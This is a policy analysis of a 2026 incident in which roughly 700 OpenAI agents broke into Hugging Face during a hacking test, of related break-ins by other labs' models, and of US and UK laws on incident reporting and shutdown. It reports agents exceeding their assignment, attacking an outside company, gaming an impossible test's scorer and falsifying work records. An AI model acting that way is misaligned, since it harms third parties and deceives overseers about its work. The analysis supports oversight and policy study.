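Soon after the breach, OpenAI promised a technical report but at first gave no date for it, while executives elsewhere in the industry pressed for details, Fortune reported on July 24. OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company over three visits and published their findings on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its report.

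*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway.

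The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work, so they researched ways to falsify them. About 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained some false entries. These were all small, and Greenblatt (2026) describes them as easy to spot in a separate summary of the investigation. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Even so, a regulator who relies on a developer's logs will need some assurance that the models could not have altered them.

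The inquiry was independent only within limits that OpenAI set. The company chose the period and questions to be investigated, which excluded the events of May, the later intrusion into its own systems, the quality of its safeguards and its handling of the incident. It could also remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge that when drafting the report they took into account the risk that harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

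The public still learned more than it otherwise would have. OpenAI's own report did not include the number of agents that took part. The company confirmed METR's figure only afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### Incidents at other developers

Other companies were affected too. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had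 hacked three companies.

These cases became public because the companies disclosed or confirmed them, so the true number is unknown. An earlier METR report documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. According to The Decoder, METR responded to the Hugging Face breach by urging developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's investigation.

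### California takes OpenAI to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta sued under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

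The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. The complaint does not show how serious the others were, and the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details.

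OpenAI rejects the charge of secrecy. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its notices to affected organisations. It also complained that the state had singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. Incidents at other companies support that last point, but they do not refute the allegation that OpenAI missed its own warnings.

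The state is seeking court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each person OpenAI misled. The court orders probably matter more than the penalties, because a judge could require better containment and monitoring.

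### The duties to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The text published by Counsel Stack calls for the report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

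SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

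New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, largely follows California's law but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under both laws, the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, tests and safeguards, and is the first to judge whether an event is reportable. Neither law sets a minimum standard for monitoring or requires a developer to stop a model after an incident.

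Congress is considering several federal versions. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) as H.R. 9477 on June 25, shortly before the breach. His office argued that the United States had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on July 23, would require both incident reporting and an off-switch. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the FRONTIER Act would send reports to an under secretary, let state attorneys general opt in to receive them, and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

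| Measure and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, such as autonomous behaviour nobody requested, escape of weights or failure of controls | 72 hours | Attorney general | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for repeat violations, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat |
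| SB 53, California (in force) | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the urgent case | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Largely the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
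| EU AI Act and its code of practice (in force; the code is voluntary) | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, loss of control, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, all outside structured testing | 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security | $2 million per day |
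| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Evasion of oversight, theft or escape of weights, dangerous capabilities, and near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per violation per day |

### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

Under SB 53 the answer is uncertain. The breach injured nobody and fell far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for reporting is deception of the developer. The agents did falsify some records, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deceit. But a developer could reply that these were small experiments aimed at a scorer and did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. The law is meant to warn the state about loss of control, yet it may not clearly cover one of the most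 serious examples so far.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap, since it excludes events within "structured testing". The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, but Hugging Face's live systems were not part of that test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies, and the government could dispute this. The AI Incident Reporting Act has a narrower exception, for behaviour that arises solely from a test designed to provoke it and that does not indicate how the model would behave in deployment. ExploitGym called for attacks on assigned targets, so an attack on an outside company would probably be reportable. The bill also covers near misses that only luck or a third party prevented from becoming serious.

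### Deadlines against the speed of events

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, so a report filed 72 hours after it began would have arrived after it ended. In practice the delay would be longer, because every deadline in the table runs from when the developer knows or believes that an incident has occurred.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20. A 72-hour deadline counted from that date would have expired on July 23, the European code's five-day deadline on July 25, a seven-day deadline on July 27 and a 15-day deadline on August 4. OpenAI told the public on July 21, so none of these rules would have made the news public sooner.

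The result changes if the reporting period starts on July 5, when responders found that agents had taken over the internal software service. A 72-hour report would then have been due on July 8, the day the agents returned to the internet, and a five-day report on July 10, the day before they entered Hugging Face's systems. A seven-day report would have been due in the middle of the attack and a 15-day report a week after it. With the shorter deadlines, an official could at least have asked why testing had resumed. The definition of a reportable event therefore matters more than a few days' difference in the deadline, and it needs to include serious containment failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

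The reporting clock starts when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer that monitors badly has less to report. This is the strongest argument for a legal duty to monitor. Lawmakers could require basic monitoring of internal agents, or start the clock when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident. Without either rule, a company that invests in detection will file more reports and get more bad publicity than one that does not.

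### The costs of compulsory monitoring

A regulator can receive the full record of an incident in confidence, and SB 53 and both federal bills exempt reports from public-records laws. Developers' objection that incident records reveal trade secrets is therefore mainly an argument against publication. It has some merit, because a full account may describe unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses that attackers could use. OpenAI allowed METR's investigators to publish only thirty direct excerpts from its models' reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred.

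The AI Incident Reporting Act would go further by barring governments from using a report to regulate or punish the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Courts could not admit the report as evidence against that developer. Officials could still use the information to respond to a danger, and anyone could sue using facts obtained independently. This protection would encourage developers to report candidly, but it would also make cases like California's harder to bring, because a state would have to establish through its own inquiries what the developer had already told the federal government.

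Users' privacy is a serious concern when monitoring covers their conversations, which can include medical, legal or commercial secrets. It matters much less for internal tests, where the records are mostly about the company's own agents. The incidents of summer 2026 came from internal tests, so a duty limited to internal agents would have covered them without giving officials access to customers' messages. Investigators would still need to protect data that the agents had taken from victims.

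False alarms are harder to avoid. Suppose a monitor checks one million agent runs, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 99 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless runs. Staff would receive 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. Checking them all at 30 minutes each would take about 550 hours. If a law required developers to send every alarm to a government office, the few that mattered would be hard to find among the rest. It would make more sense to require developers to keep a log of all alarms and to report those that staff confirm or cannot explain within a fixed time.

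Even well-chosen reports are useful only if the officials who read them understand them. California's Office of Emergency Services deals mainly with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and can learn little from a short statement about an agent's behaviour. METR's three specialists had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' work, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Few public bodies could repeat that work at short notice. New York's dedicated office may develop the expertise over time. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the government license independent organisations to assess the largest developers continuously, with access to unredacted material, so that someone outside each company already knows its systems when an incident begins.

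## A legal duty to be able to shut down: California's SB 1047

The incident-reporting laws of California and New York do not require a developer to be able to stop its model. California nearly imposed that duty in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Eight days after its introduction, the law firm Benesch called it a "kill switch" bill in *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024). Wiener amended the bill heavily over the following months, and by the end many critics were attacking wording he had already removed. The enrolled text, which is the version that went to Newsom, is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

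### Covered models and critical harm

The bill applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power at average cloud prices. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost. Fine-tuning, or further training that adjusts an existing model's weights, produced a new covered model if it used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model on that scale took on all of a developer's duties.

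The bill covered a model only if it met both the compute test and the cost test, so coverage depended on the price of computing power. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. If the price halved, the same run would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, which would then reach only runs of more than 2×10²⁶ operations. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that the compute test could only exclude models, never bring them into the bill's scope. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation. The bill would therefore have continued to cover the biggest spenders, even if cheaper models later matched the abilities that first caused concern.

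SB 1047 counted copies of a covered model as "derivatives", whether unmodified, modified or combined with other software. But the enrolled text, apparently through a drafting error, included copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10²⁵ operations only if that fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes cheaply fine-tuned versions unless they were also combined with other software. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treats any modified version as a derivative, which was probably the intention, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally. Still, developers make many cheap variants of their own models, and a developer resisting a court order could have used the literal wording in its defence.

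The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which a covered model or derivative had to cause or "materially enable". The definition had four parts:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
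- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person doing the same would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It covered harm only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. The text gave no number for "mass casualties".

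### A required switch, with the developer's own conditions

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping all of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
- any covered model that the developer controlled;
- all derivatives that the developer controlled.

The duty applied to a model's operation, so a developer could shut a model down and keep its weights. It began before training because a model can cause trouble before it is finished. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet while still in training. The bill did not prescribe a technical method for shutdown.

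The bill also did not say when a developer had to use the switch. Instead, each developer had to write a safety and security protocol, similar to the safety frameworks that companies already published. The protocol had to describe in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". Under this requirement, one company might have promised to stop a model as soon as it left its test environment, and another only once senior staff had confirmed that a critical harm was imminent. When enacting a shutdown, the developer also had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

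SB 1047 would have made it illegal for a developer to ignore its own shutdown conditions, whereas ignoring a voluntary framework risks mainly a company's reputation. The developer would have had to follow its written protocol, put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and give the Attorney General the full version on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed an annual statement.

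The developer could still change the protocol without anyone's permission, as long as it published any materially modified version within 30 days of the change. The main limit on weak protocols was a general duty to take "reasonable care" against critical harm. In judging whether a developer had met that duty, a court could consider whether its protocol was worse than those of developers with comparable models. That comparison would have helped against a single careless company, but much less if the leading developers had all weakened their promises, as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did to varying degrees in 2025 and 2026.

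### What the Attorney General could ask a court to do

Under SB 1047, no state official could have ordered a shutdown, but the Attorney General could have sued over a violation and asked a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. One ground for a suit would have been the bill's ban on using or releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which applied regardless of the developer's protocol. The state could therefore have argued that keeping a dangerous model in service was illegal even if the company's own conditions for a shutdown had not been met.

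The ban had an exception for models used only for training or "reasonable evaluation". If the bill had been in force in July 2026 and OpenAI's research model had met its size thresholds, OpenAI could have invoked this exception, because its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The state could have replied that a test that let agents break into another company was not reasonable. The duty to have a working off-switch had no such exception, so a court could also have asked why OpenAI took nine days after stopping the test to find the last version.

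In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explains that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called this standard "high but reachable when truly necessary". The decision would have rested with a court that had no financial stake in the model, but a lawsuit would have been too slow for an emergency.

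### The penalty in numbers

The maximum civil penalty would have been 10 percent of a training run's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. Those limits come to $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million run, and $50 million and $150 million for a $500 million run.

The state could have collected these penalties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This was a much lower threshold than critical harm, with its $500 million minimum. A developer that trained a $100 million model without a working off-switch would have owed no penalty if nothing went wrong and no threat was imminent, though the state could have sought an injunction. If the model had damaged another company's servers because the developer couldn't stop it, the penalty could have reached $10 million.

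A developer that put the chance of such an incident at one in twenty would have faced an expected first penalty of at most $500,000 (5 percent of $10 million), which is little incentive to build anything expensive. But the bill also allowed compensation, punitive damages and legal costs, which could have far exceeded the penalty after a serious accident. For a hosted model, the switch itself would probably have been one of the cheaper duties in the bill, though tracking every internal copy would have cost more.

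### How "full shutdown" changed

The bill that Wiener introduced on February 7, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had a much broader definition. The amended April 16 text kept it. The June 5 text narrowed it, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a new structure in its analysis for a June 18 hearing.

| Version (2024) | What the developer had to be able to stop | When the duty applied |
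|---|---|---|
| February and April | The model and all copies and derivatives on all machines in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", including rented ones | Until the developer could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities |
| June 5 | The same, but only on machines of the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, and not where someone had the model under a standard licence | Until the developer could give "reasonable assurance" that such capabilities were absent |
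| June 18 (committee proposal) | "Any of" training, a covered model, and the derivatives a developer controlled | From before training, with no exemption |
| August (enrolled) | "All of" training, and the covered models and derivatives a developer controlled | From before training, with no exemption |

The February wording did not make clear who the "person" was. On a broad reading, a developer might have needed to stop copies that strangers had downloaded. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, argued that the bill had never meant this and that the June text only clarified it. Wiener said the same of the bill in an interview reported in Transformer's *Wiener*. The August text left little room for the broad reading because it applied the word "controlled" to covered models as well as derivatives. The committee's version had limited only derivatives in this way.

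The bill did not define "controlled", which would have mattered when developers licensed closed weights to other firms. A firm that ran such a model on rented machines would have controlled its copy, but it would have been a "developer" only if it had fine-tuned the model on the scale described earlier. The original developer could have argued that it no longer controlled the copy, so the shutdown duty might have fallen on neither firm. The bill did separately require operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers.

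The June committee amendments also widened the duty in one respect. Until then, a developer could avoid it by certifying that its model lacked dangerous capabilities and would not come close to having them. According to a transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener accepted the removal of this exemption at the committee hearing. Every covered model then needed a switch, even if its developer believed it was harmless. This was sensible, because a developer that has misjudged its model is the one most likely to need the switch.

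In other respects, the enrolled bill gave developers more freedom than the February version. The February text required them to list the conditions that "would require" a shutdown and barred them from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The enrolled text required them to list the conditions under which they "would enact" a shutdown, and its ban covered use and release but not training.

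The courts' role also changed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, courts could order a model shut down or its weights deleted, but only after harm or under an imminent threat. Penalties had no such condition. In August, Wiener applied the condition to penalties instead, left injunctions to the ordinary rules and stopped naming shutdown and deletion as remedies. A judge could probably still have ordered either, because the text allowed any relief the court considered appropriate. Calvin presented the changes as a simplification, but they might also have let the state act before harm occurred, for example by asking a court to make a developer install a missing shutdown switch.

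### What counted as careful enough

In early versions of the bill, a developer could escape the main duties only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability and certified this under penalty of perjury. The June text required "reasonable assurance", and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the penalty of perjury.

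A developer that tests a model thoroughly and still misses a danger may have failed to provide assurance but may well have taken reasonable care, because care is judged by conduct rather than results. Calvin wrote that the change recognised that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care is also the usual standard in negligence law, so judges have long experience with it. By August, Wiener had therefore answered the objection that the bill demanded proof of safety that nobody could give. But the change would also have made the state's case harder to prove, because a harmful outcome alone would not have shown that the developer broke the law.

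The California Chamber of Commerce raised a different objection in April, arguing that a developer could not foresee or block every harmful use, so liability should fall on the user who intended the harm (CalChamber, 2024). The August text partly addressed this objection by limiting critical harms to those the developer had caused or materially enabled. Calvin gives the example of a malicious person who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not have been responsible, because its model made no real difference. Where the model did make a difference, the developer could still have been liable alongside the user. No change of wording could have settled that disagreement, which was also part of the dispute over open models.

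### Cost, start-ups and unclear terms

OpenAI opposed the bill and warned that companies would leave California. In a reply copied on the Longterm Wiki, Wiener said that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving the head office would not avoid it. He added that the technology industry had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law and had been wrong. Under the bill, he said, large developers would do what they had already promised, "namely, test their large models for catastrophic safety risk".

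That is a good answer to the claim that testing would be ruinous, but the bill also included state audit rules, signed statements to the Attorney General and liability for companies that broke their own protocols, none of which the companies had promised. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, came to a more favourable view of the bill than OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

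Trade associations, including TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill, as did the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wiener told journalists that the bill was "not looking to cover startups", and added the $100 million test in June to make this explicit. After the August amendments, From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* still complained that the fines could bankrupt any individual or small company. The enrolled text does not support this. Only those who spent more than $100 million on training or more than $10 million on fine-tuning counted as developers, and the main penalty was a percentage of the cost of training. A well-funded young company could have crossed the lower threshold, but an ordinary start-up building products on someone else's model could not have done so by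 accident.

Several complaints about vague wording also no longer applied by August. In July, Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) said it was unclear how the bill would affect companies that used their models only in-house, because the ban referred to commercial or public use. The final ban covered any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, so it clearly applied to a developer's everyday internal work. CalChamber had called the definition of a reportable incident vague, and the final version required that an incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm.

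Other terms were open to interpretation, and courts could disagree about what "unreasonable risk" meant or how quickly a developer had to act to be "prompt". Laws often use such terms and leave regulators and courts to work out what they mean. The bill provided for binding rules on audits and advisory guidance on risk from 2027, but developers would have had to write their first protocols without either.

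### Evidence, and who should regulate

Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, said after the amendments that there was still "little evidentiary basis for the bill". The policy writer Dean Ball set out this objection more fully in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. Ball accepted that if frontier models were about to become as dangerous as supporters feared, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond. But he thought public policy should react to known facts, and that the warnings of eminent researchers were not enough. He said he would change his mind if the evidence changed.

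Redrafting the bill could not resolve the disagreement between supporters, who wanted safeguards in place before a disaster, and critics, who wanted better reason to expect one. The break-ins by several companies' models in 2026 provide some of the evidence critics wanted, though none came close to the bill's definition of critical harm. They are stronger evidence for requiring developers to be able to shut down their models than for the bill's predictions about weapons or mass casualties, because a developer may need to shut a model down long before the damage reaches the bill's $500 million threshold.

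OpenAI also argued that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate frontier models, since the risks concern national security and companies would otherwise face a different law in each state. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one. The enrolled bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it or where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and it would have required developers to consider guidance from federal standards bodies. These provisions reduced the risk of conflict with the federal government, but not the risk that other states would pass different rules. More than two years later, Congress is still considering bills that would require an off-switch.

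### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 9 the next day, as Kris Yotam's wiki records. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. An override required two-thirds of the members of each house. The Senate's final vote exceeded the 27 needed, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the required 54, and the legislature let the veto stand.

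In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He did not single out the shutdown duty for criticism.

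The final text did not resolve Newsom's objection about size. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but a model that cost less than $100 million to train would still not have been covered, however dangerous it was. Any change that satisfied Newsom would have made the bill worse for its other critics, who wanted to protect smaller developers. His second objection is weaker for a shutdown duty than for other safeguards, because a general-purpose model can serve a hospital and a homework app on the same day, and its developer needs to be able to stop it whichever use goes wrong.

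In his veto message, Newsom rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. But he insisted that regulation rest on evidence, and criticised the bill as "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". This was close to Ball's and Lofgren's position, though Newsom was more willing to put safeguards into law before a disaster.

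### Why the duty disappeared from California law

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to follow its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) describes SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. Developers would have to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, but the state would not prescribe particular safeguards, such as an off-switch.

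In July 2025 the committee proposed a weaker substitute, requiring developers to disclose whether, after a critical incident, they could shut down the models they controlled. In its analysis, the committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only" and that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to keep that ability. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, still without such a requirement.

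SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and places heavier duties on developers with high revenue, so a small, dangerous model can escape it just as easily. Newsom still signed it, which suggests that he found a size threshold acceptable for a disclosure law, where missing a dangerous model deprives the public of some information, but less acceptable for a law that required companies to build particular safeguards. If so, the shutdown requirement was dropped along with the other mandatory safeguards, even though by August 2024 it covered only models that a developer controlled and let the developer decide when to shut them down.

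## A government power to order a shutdown: the AI Kill Switch Act and the UK amendments

SB 1047 would have let each developer decide when to use its off-switch, though the courts could have stepped in slowly if needed. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a similar power aimed at data centres.

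The draft that Lieu's office posted is dated July 13. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill introduced ten days later as having the same cost and revenue thresholds, reporting deadline, exclusion for tests and maximum fines. The main terms therefore seem not to have changed, and the draft explains more fully how the power would work.

### Which companies the bill covers

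The bill applies only to companies that offer AI technology to others, for example through an online service, and meet two size tests. A company must operate an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and it and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A system that cost $1 billion to develop but had not yet earned anything would therefore fall outside the bill. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

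The AI Kill Switch Act would place the shutdown duty on whoever runs the system as a service, whereas SB 1047 placed it on developers. A cloud company that sold enough access to another firm's model might therefore need its own switch. This approach makes sense for a model like Claude, which customers can buy on several cloud platforms.

The revenue test is harder to defend, because the newest models have no revenue from the previous year. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If "technology" means a particular model, the bill would not have covered GPT-6 Astra in 2026, however many people used it. The bill could also mean that a company qualifies through its established products and then owes the duty for every expensive system it runs. The U.S. House of Representatives draft gives this reading some support by referring to "a covered technology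 of such covered entity", but does not settle the matter.

The bill calls for the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by regulation within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, national security, the systems' abilities and how companies release model weights. Annual updates would keep the thresholds from going out of date, as SB 1047's might have. They would also let the Secretary extend the law to companies that Congress never had in mind, because the draft sets no minimum for the revised thresholds.

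### The four required capabilities

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the department. Within 90 days, CISA would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, so that the system no longer produces answers or actions;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
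- shut the system down.

The draft does not explain how the last of these differs from the first. Shutting down could include ending a training run, as it expressly did in SB 1047, or it could mean only switching off the machines and software that serve customers. The difference matters because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training.

CISA would have 90 days to issue the binding rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown, so companies might have to build the switch before the standards were available. The draft also doesn't require companies to test the switch. A company could comply for years and discover only in an emergency that some copies of its model kept running.

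### What would justify an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that one of four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred. One is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The other three require no damage: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down; concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario".

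The draft defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, paraphrases the definition as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. The draft is broader because it does not require the goal to be risky. A coding agent that hid a failed test from a monitor might meet the definition of concealment, although few people would want to shut down a national service because of it.

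This breadth would let an official act before the damage is done. But because the threshold for acting is so low, almost all the restraint on the official comes from the bill's separate requirement that the response ordered from a company be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

Some supporters describe the power more broadly than the draft does. In a statement released by Lieu's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft uses similar words only for the capabilities companies must build. It does not allow a shutdown order based on a credible risk alone, before any incident has occurred.

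### From the order to the courts

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement or a judge's. The company could object only after complying.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the order, save the weights and activity records, notify users and confirm compliance | Company | As soon as practicable |
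| Verify compliance through audits, system data or inspection | CISA | No deadline |
| Report to Congress on the incident and the order | Secretary | No deadline |
| Ask the Secretary to reconsider | Company | Within 48 hours; the order stays in force |
| Decide on that request | Secretary, through CISA | Within five days; silence counts as a refusal |
| Ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order | Company | Within 60 days of the order |

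A company that received an order on Monday morning would have until Wednesday morning to ask for reconsideration, and might wait until the following Monday for an answer. It could go to court sooner, and the draft does not remove appeals courts' ordinary power to suspend an agency's order while they review it. However, the draft sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it, so a government that had acted on weak evidence could keep a model switched off without having to keep justifying the shutdown.

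The duty to save the weights rules out deleting them, at least at first. Investigators need the original model to find out what went wrong, and a company that wins in court needs the weights to restart it. The saved files would still need protection from theft.

Verification is one of the bill's more useful provisions because a company can lose track of running copies of a model, as OpenAI's nine-day search for the last version of its research model showed. Inspectors with access to system records would have a better chance of finding those copies.

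### Fines of up to $20 million a day

A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. Before imposing either fine, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and consider its culpability, its record and whether it had reported the violation itself.

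Even the larger fine might be less than the revenue a company would lose by shutting down. Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 comes to about $127 million a day, and the maximum fine would be roughly 16 percent of that. A company that considered only its income could do better by ignoring a full shutdown order and paying the fine. A lawsuit by the Attorney General is the stronger sanction, because a company that defied the resulting court order would be in contempt.

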